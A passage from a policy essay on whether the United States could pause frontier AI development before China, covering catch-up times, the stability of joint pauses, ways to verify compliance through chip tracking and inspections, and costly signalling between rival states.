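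Gan's results for other followers, each starting six months behind, help narrow this down. The last two columns apply when both states have paused and the follower later begins to cheat.

| Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of joint pause | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (Gan's main case) | 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
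| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If the leader pauses with a six-month lead, a follower with equal compute catches up in less than six months, because it can do the same work with more chips than the leader had when it did that work.

The follower in the main case does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. China has much more compute than that. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1. By Gan's square-root rule, China's research speed is then 0.29 to 0.38 of the American one, which falls between the second and third rows, so the catch-up time is eight or nine months.

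The catch-up time may be shorter still, because individual laboratories build frontier models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast. The Chinese laboratory would then work at about 0.53 times the American laboratory's pre-pause speed and catch up in about seven months.

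These conversions are rough, since research depends on people and data as well as chips. A longer lag would also increase every figure in the table. But seven to nine months is a safer planning figure than a full year, which would assume a weaker Chinese research effort than the one implied by the chip numbers.

### Why the window shrinks during a joint pause

When both states pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has more compute than one that starts on the first day, so it reaches the leader's frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's main case, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 if the programme starts after one year, and to 5.7 if it starts after two, which leaves the leader less than half the original time to respond.

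Gan then asks how long two states would choose to keep such an agreement. In the last section's notation, each state values racing while the other pauses (*T*) at 3.2, a joint pause (*R*) at 2.5, a race (*P*) at 1.0 and pausing while the other races (*S*) at 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race.

Suppose inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other side can still respond if they find it within *w* months. Gan's *w* is the catch-up time minus the restart time only, because detection is left to chance. As in the last section's example, a cheat caught in time gets only the value of a race. The chance that the inspectors find nothing in time is *e*^(−*mw*), so honesty pays when

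*e*^(−*mw*)(*T* − *P*) ≤ *R* − *P*.

With Gan's figures, *m* times *w* must be at least 0.383 to deter cheating. At the start, when *w* is 12, that requires 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. Inspectors would then catch a cheat in time in only 32 per cent of cases. That is enough to deter because a successful cheat gains little, getting 3.2 instead of the 2.5 from complying, while one who is caught loses a lot, getting only 1.0. A first mover may well want better odds, since the other 68 per cent of attempts would succeed.

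Inspections also lower each state's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27 times *m*. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will accept more than 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the catch-up time is shorter than this, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each state's payoff by more than the pause adds. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two states would no longer agree to continue the pause.

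If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. A state that starts cheating after that could not catch up before the pause in the example is due to end at month 36. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement is possible. The two states can also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. That makes the joint pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

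A faster build-up of chips shortens the agreement. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends at month 10.9. A stronger follower also shortens it, to month 8.0 in the second row of the table and month 2.5 in the third. China seems to fall between these two rows.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that most of the inputs are choices. Gan had no evidence to guide the values that the states place on survival or on controlling AI, and also chose the cost of monitoring. The growth of compute and the square-root rule are assumptions too. The pause begins when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering, which is still some way off. The AI Futures Project's staff give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for a similar milestone, the full automation of coding.

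The leader might cheat too. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if it does, even though the leader is also accumulating chips. If the follower's response time shrinks as well, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9 in one version of the model.

Another problem is that the game uses milder risks than the rest of the paper. A race ends in catastrophe 40 per cent of the time in the game, but 80 per cent of the time in Gan's simulation of two states racing at full speed. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating early on would fear the race too much to restart, the weakness described in the last section. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4.

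In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the follower then has nobody to copy from, and the leader is still first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. Being overtaken temporarily is a disaster only if the rival can use its advantage before the leader regains the lead, for example in war or to cripple the leader's laboratories.

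The estimated benefit of pausing alone depends most on what is assumed to happen after one country wins the race. Gan finds that a 12-month American pause spent on safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29, close to the 27 per cent for a joint pause of the same length. These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 99 per cent to 94.

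A treaty therefore shouldn't be based on the exact dates. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it depends only on a growing stock of chips and a follower that does some research of its own.

### Making the lead last

The follower catches up by copying (diffusion) and by doing its own research, so the paused leader can try to slow either. In Gan's main case, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

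Much of the copying happens through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A pause doesn't stop this, because the better models stay on sale. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for a shortage of chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention because it may matter a great deal and is easier to fix than the other routes for copying. A paused company might restrict suspicious accounts or show users less of a model's reasoning, though that would make its product a little worse for honest customers.

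Theft could end the lead overnight, because a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is a copy of the model. Gan's formula, which models diffusion as a steady flow, doesn't cover this danger. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distillation, stealing weights or copying research secrets, and adds that the laboratories are not on track to withstand a state's spies. A pause might make theft more tempting, since the best model would stay worth stealing for the whole year. But companies could spend that year on security. The AI Futures Project thinks that pausing while "sprinting to increase security" could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI systems become superhuman.

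The follower's own research depends largely on chips, so selling it chips shortens the paused leader's advantage and denying them lengthens it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Both estimates apply while American companies continue development. They suggest that the first mover would want chip controls in place before it paused, unless it meant to trade them for something.

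The leader can also slow down instead of stopping, and it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In Gan's main case, this takes only 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with half at full speed. With a compute advantage of nine to one, the same formula gives about 5.6 per cent. Parrack similarly argues that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. But the gap still narrows if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research and copying combined. A leader can therefore stay ahead for years while its lead shrinks to the point where it has almost no time to respond if something goes wrong.

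### Whether a paused programme can restart

All of this assumes that the first mover can restart when it needs to. A critic might object that during a pause investors stop paying for chips and researchers leave, so nobody is ready to restart when the government gives the order.

In Gan's model, each month of delay in restarting development shortens the joint pause by about four months. The pause holds until month 18.9 with no delay, month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

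Money looks like the easier part of the problem. The AI Futures Project's simplest plan would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Revenue would continue, engineers would keep the data centres running, and the chips would be available for a restart. But this leaves no compute for safety research, which is a main reason to pause. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause of this kind leaves a 71 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 29 per cent if the research chips go to safety research instead. Splitting compute between customers and safety research would probably work better. For a slowdown, the AI Futures Project suggests giving 70 per cent of compute to customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose results companies must publish.

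Keeping skilled staff is harder. A national pause at least leaves them no domestic competitor to join, and safety research would keep many of them in practice, since it uses the same tools and often the same models. Still, some joined to build new models and would soon leave if they could only study existing ones. Others might go abroad, which would slow the restart and speed up the follower. A government that wants to be able to restart could pay staff to stay, keep a training run planned and tested, and decide in advance who can order it to begin.

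There is little direct evidence on how fast a restart would be. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a laboratory can lose that much time and recover. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline for 18 days in June. This halted their use but not development, so it is better evidence of the power to stop than of the ability to restart. Anthropic has committed to two small experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research and a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the second would delay dangerous capabilities by only two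 or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Nobody has yet stopped all frontier research in a country for a year and then restarted it. The nearest precedent may be nuclear testing, where the Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States to resume when the halt of 1958–61 ended.

A restart could also be too fast. If compute doubles every six months, a state that pauses for a year restarts with four times the compute, plus any ideas its researchers have saved up. The AI Futures Project calls idle compute "dry tinder" for this reason, and worries about it most in long international pauses. In a joint pause, a state that can restart in a week can also break the agreement in a week, which would give its rival less time to respond.

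Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway. Lifland also thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. The lead can therefore protect only the first part of such a plan. If China needs seven to nine months to catch up and an American restart takes two, the United States would have five to seven months to find out whether China will join the pause.

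## Whether cheating can be seen in time

A leader that pauses can use its remaining months well only if it knows what its rival is doing. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the assurance dilemma and predicts that technology will help with it.

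In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. Verification is for states that can't trust a rival's intentions. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident that the other is constrained.

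Enforcement is what a state does after it detects a violation. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps complying long after the other side has stopped. The state that paused first can respond by restarting its own laboratories without a court ruling or an ally's consent, but its government would still have to decide that the evidence was good enough.

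### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. With enough access, its rival would detect cheating at once. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal.

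In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Write *a* for the chance that a month of secret work succeeds, *d* for the chance that the rival detects a month of work that hasn't succeeded, and *x* for what the work costs. *G* is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who is caught, and *J* is what the deal saves both sides together. Leaving out the small discount from one month to the next, the rival can deter cheating when

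(*a* + *d*(1 − *a*))*J* ≥ *aG* − *x*.

The left side is the most that the cheat could lose if the deal ended, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose *a* is 0.1, *x* is 0.2 and *J* is 2. If *G* is 10, the rival needs at least a one in three chance of detecting each month's work. If *G* is 20, it needs at least an 89 per cent chance. A decisive advantage in AI would mean a very large *G*, so a pause needs closer monitoring than most arms agreements do.

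Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, two states could always find a level of monitoring that supports a deal, even if the monitoring state could respond only slowly. This result doesn't carry over to a state that pauses first. In the model, a state that detects cheating is in the same position as it would have been without a deal. A state that pauses first is in a worse position because it has been losing ground since the day it stopped, and even perfect monitoring can't reverse that loss.

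Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The period's most successful agreement covered only the construction of the largest warships, which spies could track without anyone's permission.

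Gan's model, discussed in the last section, assumed that monitoring has a downside for both states, and Coe and Vaynman explain what that downside is. With AI, the two sides would probably fear different things. The leader has better methods and models, so it has more to lose if an inspector steals something. The follower might worry, as Britain did, that inspection would reveal how weak it is, in this case through a count of its chips.

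### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that some technologies make this problem much worse than others. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because an inspector examining a technology that is used everywhere can also learn about much else.

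| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: agreements with a wide choice of verification methods | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no agreements |

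Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless an inspector can examine its inner workings, which no state will want to reveal. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they can build, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Pessimism about detecting cheating applies best to an agreement that bans military AI and allows the rest. A pause stops all frontier training, so inspectors wouldn't have to determine whether a new model was military or civilian. But they would have to distinguish training a new model from ordinary use of an old one, and the same chips can do both.

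In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial plant that draws a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so it is fairly easy to monitor. But it may also serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Someone checking whether a training run stayed below a limit could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its chips and how its best laboratory works.

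### Opening one's own data centres

If the United States paused and invited Chinese inspectors into every American data centre, China would learn that the United States had stopped, but the inspections wouldn't help the United States catch a secret Chinese programme. The offer might still encourage China to join the pause, and both sides could try out inspection equipment.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need no access to the other country, those that need its consent, and those that need rules about hardware. A state that pauses before its rival has agreed to anything is largely limited to the first group, which includes satellites and spies. Its monitoring is therefore weakest at the start, but its lead is longest then. A rival that has promised nothing also has less to hide, though it might conceal some progress to avoid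 prompting the paused state to resume development.

The difficulty begins when the rival says it has stopped. Suppose the United States pauses on January 1, when China is eight months from catching up. China carries on openly and promises to stop on April 1, when it will be five months away. If it then continues in secret at full speed, it catches up on September 1. An American restart takes two months, so the order must go out by July 1. If analysts and the president need another month to check a suspicious sign and make a decision, Washington must see the first sign by June 1, two months after China's promised stop. If working in secret halves China's speed, China catches up the following February 1, and Washington has until November 1 to see the first sign.

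Suppose matching the American frontier takes a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 of these chips would need 116 days, within the five months, while a site with 1,000 would need about 32 years. The United States would therefore have to know by June 1 that none of China's very large sites was training a frontier model, and that China had no such site that the United States didn't know about.

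*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in much the same way. A verifier has to check that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims, and then rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Timing matters for both, since, as Daley points out, inspectors who discover a banned run after the model is finished and copied can report the violation, but too late to serve as a warning.

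### How the methods work

The judgements on readiness in this table come from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Ready to use? | What a state may have to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Yes, with physical access | How much compute it has, and where |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips | Perhaps only a general location |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, data and models, if security fails |
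| Limits on connections between chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Layout of the data centre, but no code |
| Network taps and power sensors | Needs development and testing | The pace and pattern of its research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Whatever its staff know |
| National intelligence | Yes | Nothing by agreement |

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips. A state declares its stock, inspectors count it and install cameras, and both sides then track new chips as they leave the factories. These checks can show that declared chips stay where they should be, but they work less well for chips sold before counting began. If the first count misses many of these, every later count is less reliable. Servers in known places can also verify roughly where a chip is by sending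 it signals, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. This requires a secret key inside the chip that nobody can extract.

**Inspecting data centres.** Operators would declare their sites, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed scheme. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 would take 28 hours.

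Governments would look for existing chips using supply records, compulsory reporting, power consumption data, intelligence and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and secure devices on the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work. The United States and China could each verify the other independently. A state could still expel the inspectors, but this would warn the other side, which could restart development the same day.

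**Checking workloads.** An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are running. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned one. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for 6.5 million, the remaining 0.7 million are enough for 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the treaty's limit. To rule out a violation, the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chip-hours. But the same remainder is only a four-hundredth of the 10²⁷ run in the earlier example, so an inspector who wants to know whether China is about to catch up can tolerate far larger gaps than one enforcing the treaty.

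To check that the records are true, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and power meters would show whether the total activity matches the declared jobs. A simpler idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside the group. The slow connections would be enough to send answers to customers, but not for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

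These methods fit pretraining better than other kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover other stages. Training on graded tasks looks much more like ordinary use of a model than pretraining does, and a count of chip-hours would not show what AI agents were working on.

**Interviews and whistleblowers.** People are the best source on research that needs few chips. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Suppose 200 people know, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent over a year, but only 28 per cent in the two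 months that the United States has in the example. The chance could be much lower in a state that punishes informants severely. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large secret can last a long time.

**National intelligence.** Satellites can find construction sites and power lines, and spies and intercepted messages may reveal what goes on inside. None of this needs the other state's consent, so the first mover would have it from the first day. Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear, and other countries would find the evidence hard to check. A state that published the evidence might also lose the source it needs to detect the next violation.

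### What is ready now

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that simple methods would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of a control tower. Inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, examine the hardware and review company data. This is plausible for a data centre with inspectors in it, but the argument applies less well to a site that nobody has declared.

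Baker and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion from a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around technical methods until engineers make much more progress. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they studied need years of development, although one device for monitoring chips might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. They also stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

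That substitution has a drawback, because the methods that work today mostly put foreigners inside data centres, and those that would reveal less still need work. A state that wanted to verify a pause in December 2026 would therefore face a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, though developing the less revealing methods could ease it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a less intrusive scheme that would combine special hardware in ordinary data centres with a jointly verified centre, which could check computations without revealing private data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judges that, with enough preparation, checking limits on AI development would become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons was.

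Some Chinese researchers want to do this preparation. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for records that reveal tampering and for mathematical proofs that disclose neither a model's weights nor its data. In November, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper first turns broad promises into specific claims that someone can check, then discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept a monitoring device designed entirely by the other.

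The paper makes modest proposals for shared safety commitments and leaves more ambitious measures for more capable systems. Its methods still need research, testing and talks with officials, and it doesn't show that Beijing would admit an inspector. But Chinese officials who reject a slowdown could still support work on verification, since doing so wouldn't commit them to anything.

How much certainty is enough is a political judgement that better technology won't settle. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so banning underground tests required inspections. The two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides failed to agree,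 and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Negotiators on AI would have the same argument about how large a hidden training run they must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could treat any remaining doubt as proof that a pause can't be verified. Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, and measure what the systems detect and what information they leak. An international group of scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear testing, while the United States in the example above has until June 1.

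## What a pause tells a rival

Inspectors and satellites can show a state what its rival is doing, but not what the rival wants. Uncertainty about the rival's aims matters most when both states would prefer a joint pause and each keeps racing only because it fears the other. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. A state that attempts reassurance tries to escape the dilemma by giving its rival better information about its own aims. Words don't help much, because a hostile state would use the same ones. A pause requires a sacrifice, so the rival might learn more from it.

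### How large a gesture must be

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly gestures can build trust between two trustworthy states if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the game behind this result and had people play it in a laboratory.

The game has two players and two rounds. Each player is either peaceful or hostile and knows only its own type. Both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete, see what the other did, and choose again. In the second round, a peaceful player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it competes while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are swapped. Either type gets 0 if both compete and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other competes. The first-round payoffs are these numbers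 times α, so α measures how much is at stake in the first round.

Write *t* for the chance, as each player sees it, that the other is peaceful. When *t* is below one half, the payoffs imply that only peaceful players make the gesture if

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If α is smaller, a hostile player also makes the gesture, wins the other's trust and exploits it in the second round, when more is at stake. If α is larger, even a peaceful player won't risk making the gesture.

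Suppose *t* is 0.25, so α has to lie between 0.5 and 1. At α = 0.75, a peaceful player who makes the gesture gets 1.5 now and 2 later if the other is peaceful, and loses 0.75 if the other is hostile. The player's average payoff is 0.25 × 3.5 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.31. The table gives both types' average payoffs over the two rounds, assuming each player takes a gesture as proof of peaceful aims.

| α | Peaceful player: gesture / none | Hostile player: gesture / none | Who makes the gesture |
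|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.06 | 0.38 / 0.13 | Both types |
| 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.38 | Only peaceful players |
| 2 | 0 / 0.50 | −0.50 / 1.00 | Neither |

However low the level of trust *t*, some suitable size α exists for the first gesture. Kydd infers that peaceful states can always reassure each other, starting with smaller gestures if they trust each other less. But when *t* is 0.1, α must lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes of a pause that precisely.

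In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, 321 players, nearly all students, behaved partly as Kydd's theory predicts. Peaceful players made nearly 85 per cent of the largest gestures but fewer than 60 per cent of the smallest, so a large gesture was better evidence that a player was peaceful. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were moderate. But when each player had only a one in three chance of being peaceful, they still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Low initial trust did more harm than the theory predicts, which is a bad sign for Washington and Beijing.

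For a leading state, α depends on how much of its lead the first step puts at risk. A two-week halt risks almost nothing, and a government determined to dominate might offer one in return for a trade deal. A one-year halt risks the whole lead if China can catch up in seven to nine months.

In the game, both players make their first gesture at once, but in a staggered pause, the first state to pause reveals its aims before it learns its rival's. It most needs to know whether the rival will follow, and it can learn that only from the rival's response. Pausing first helps if the rival has been racing out of fear, because it shows that the leader is peaceful. A rival that is racing to win would welcome that as a chance to get ahead.

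### Four ways to pay for a signal

Political scientists long distinguished the two kinds of costly signal that Fearon described in the 1990s. Quek (2020) adds two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by classifying signals according to when a state incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on what it does later. The examples here apply the scheme to AI.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | What it pays depends on what it does later |
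|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost: erasing a half-trained model | Reducible cost: a deposit that it gets back if it keeps its word |
| It pays later | Instalment cost: running an inspection centre for ten years | Tied hands: a public pledge that it would be ashamed to break |

Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war after sending a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. These results may not apply to a pause, because a state that pauses wants to reassure its rival rather than threaten it.

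In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of cost to the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. They think sunk and instalment costs would do little to reassure rivals. A government that plans to dominate its rivals gains more from keeping them calm than one with no such plan, so it would willingly bear the same costs. Costs that depend on later conduct are more promising because they change what the state gains by breaking its word. But a state with overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation or a lost deposit. Governments also change, so a signal from one president may be weak evidence of what the next will do.

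A pause has an advantage over spending money as a signal of peaceful intent. A billion dollars is worth about the same to a peaceful government as to a domineering one, but a lead in AI is worth more to the domineering one, so losing months of progress should hurt it more. Yoder and Haynes describe cuts in military spending the same way, because such cuts do the most harm to a state that wants to expand.

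On the day a government announces a twelve-month pause, it has given up nothing yet. It makes the sacrifice gradually and can stop whenever it likes. Quek finds this weakness in some instalment costs, which a state incurs over time. Six months into an American pause, Beijing would have much better evidence of American intentions, but by then the United States would have lost most of its lead.

### Osgood's plan for small steps

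The American psychologist Charles Osgood offered a way to build trust gradually in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side begins without waiting for an agreement and follows these rules:

1. It announces the general policy, and then announces each step in advance with a date and a reason.
2. It invites the rival to respond to each step, but leaves the form of the response open.
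3. It takes each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way that the rival can check.
4. It continues for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.
5. It starts with small risks and takes larger ones only as the rival reciprocates.
6. It keeps enough force to retaliate throughout, and resists firmly if the rival tries to take advantage.

President Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests is the best-known precedent for pausing first. In an AI version, Washington might begin by announcing when American companies will delay their next large training runs and inviting Beijing to take any comparable step.

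Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay mentioned earlier would set AI progress back by only two or three days. By the same estimates, making companies wait 14 days before they use each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The training delay is the sort of small, safe step that Osgood recommends in his fifth rule, but in Kydd's game a rival learns nothing from a gesture that small, because a hostile state would make it too.

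The fourth and sixth rules are harder to apply to AI. A nuclear-armed state could still destroy its rival after a year of unanswered gestures, but a paused AI leader has perhaps five to seven months in which it can still respond effectively, and every month of full halt uses one of them. The leader could keep up a long series of gestures only if most of them required it to give up something other than its lead, such as money or secrecy.

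### The case for pausing at once

Lifland wants to begin with a much larger step, the immediate pause on AI research mentioned earlier. He argued on December 1, 2026, that the American lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks it will take to make superintelligence safe, even with AI systems helping with the research. A pause would buy time and show Beijing that Washington is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

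If Lifland is right about the time needed, a slowdown by the United States alone, as in Amodei's plan, uses up some of its lead without providing enough time to make AI safe. Lifland notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in the November essay. Pausing first at least uses the lead to seek an agreement with Beijing that might provide enough time. If Beijing refuses, Washington will know more about its rival.

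Few supporters of a pause go this far. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" The dialogue quotes three real advocates, all of whom want other powers to stop as well. Lifland also wants other powers to stop but would have the United States go first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar order for companies, in which a laboratory stops training, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows.

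Some people would prefer a promise to pause if others pause, since it risks less. Irving replies that a company that makes this promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about others' choices, which companies rarely do, so the promise isn't simply an easier version of pausing.

The same objection applies to Lifland's plan to resume if China won't agree. Washington would have to decide when the talks had failed. Beijing would gain on the United States every month the talks continued, so it could keep negotiating in apparent good faith without ever agreeing to anything. A deadline for resuming development would limit this, but Beijing would then know how long it needed to wait.

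### What Beijing would conclude

Lifland assumes that Beijing would take a pause as evidence that the United States is serious. Whether it would depends on why Beijing thinks the United States stopped. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington would be content with a lasting joint pause and an 80 per cent chance that it wants to dominate. If a government content with a joint pause would pause unprompted 60 per cent of the time, and one seeking dominance only 10 per cent, an unprompted pause should raise the first estimate from 20 to 60 per cent. After a frightening accident, even a government seeking dominance might well pause. If the chances of pausing are then 80 and 60 per cent, the estimate rises only to 25 per cent.

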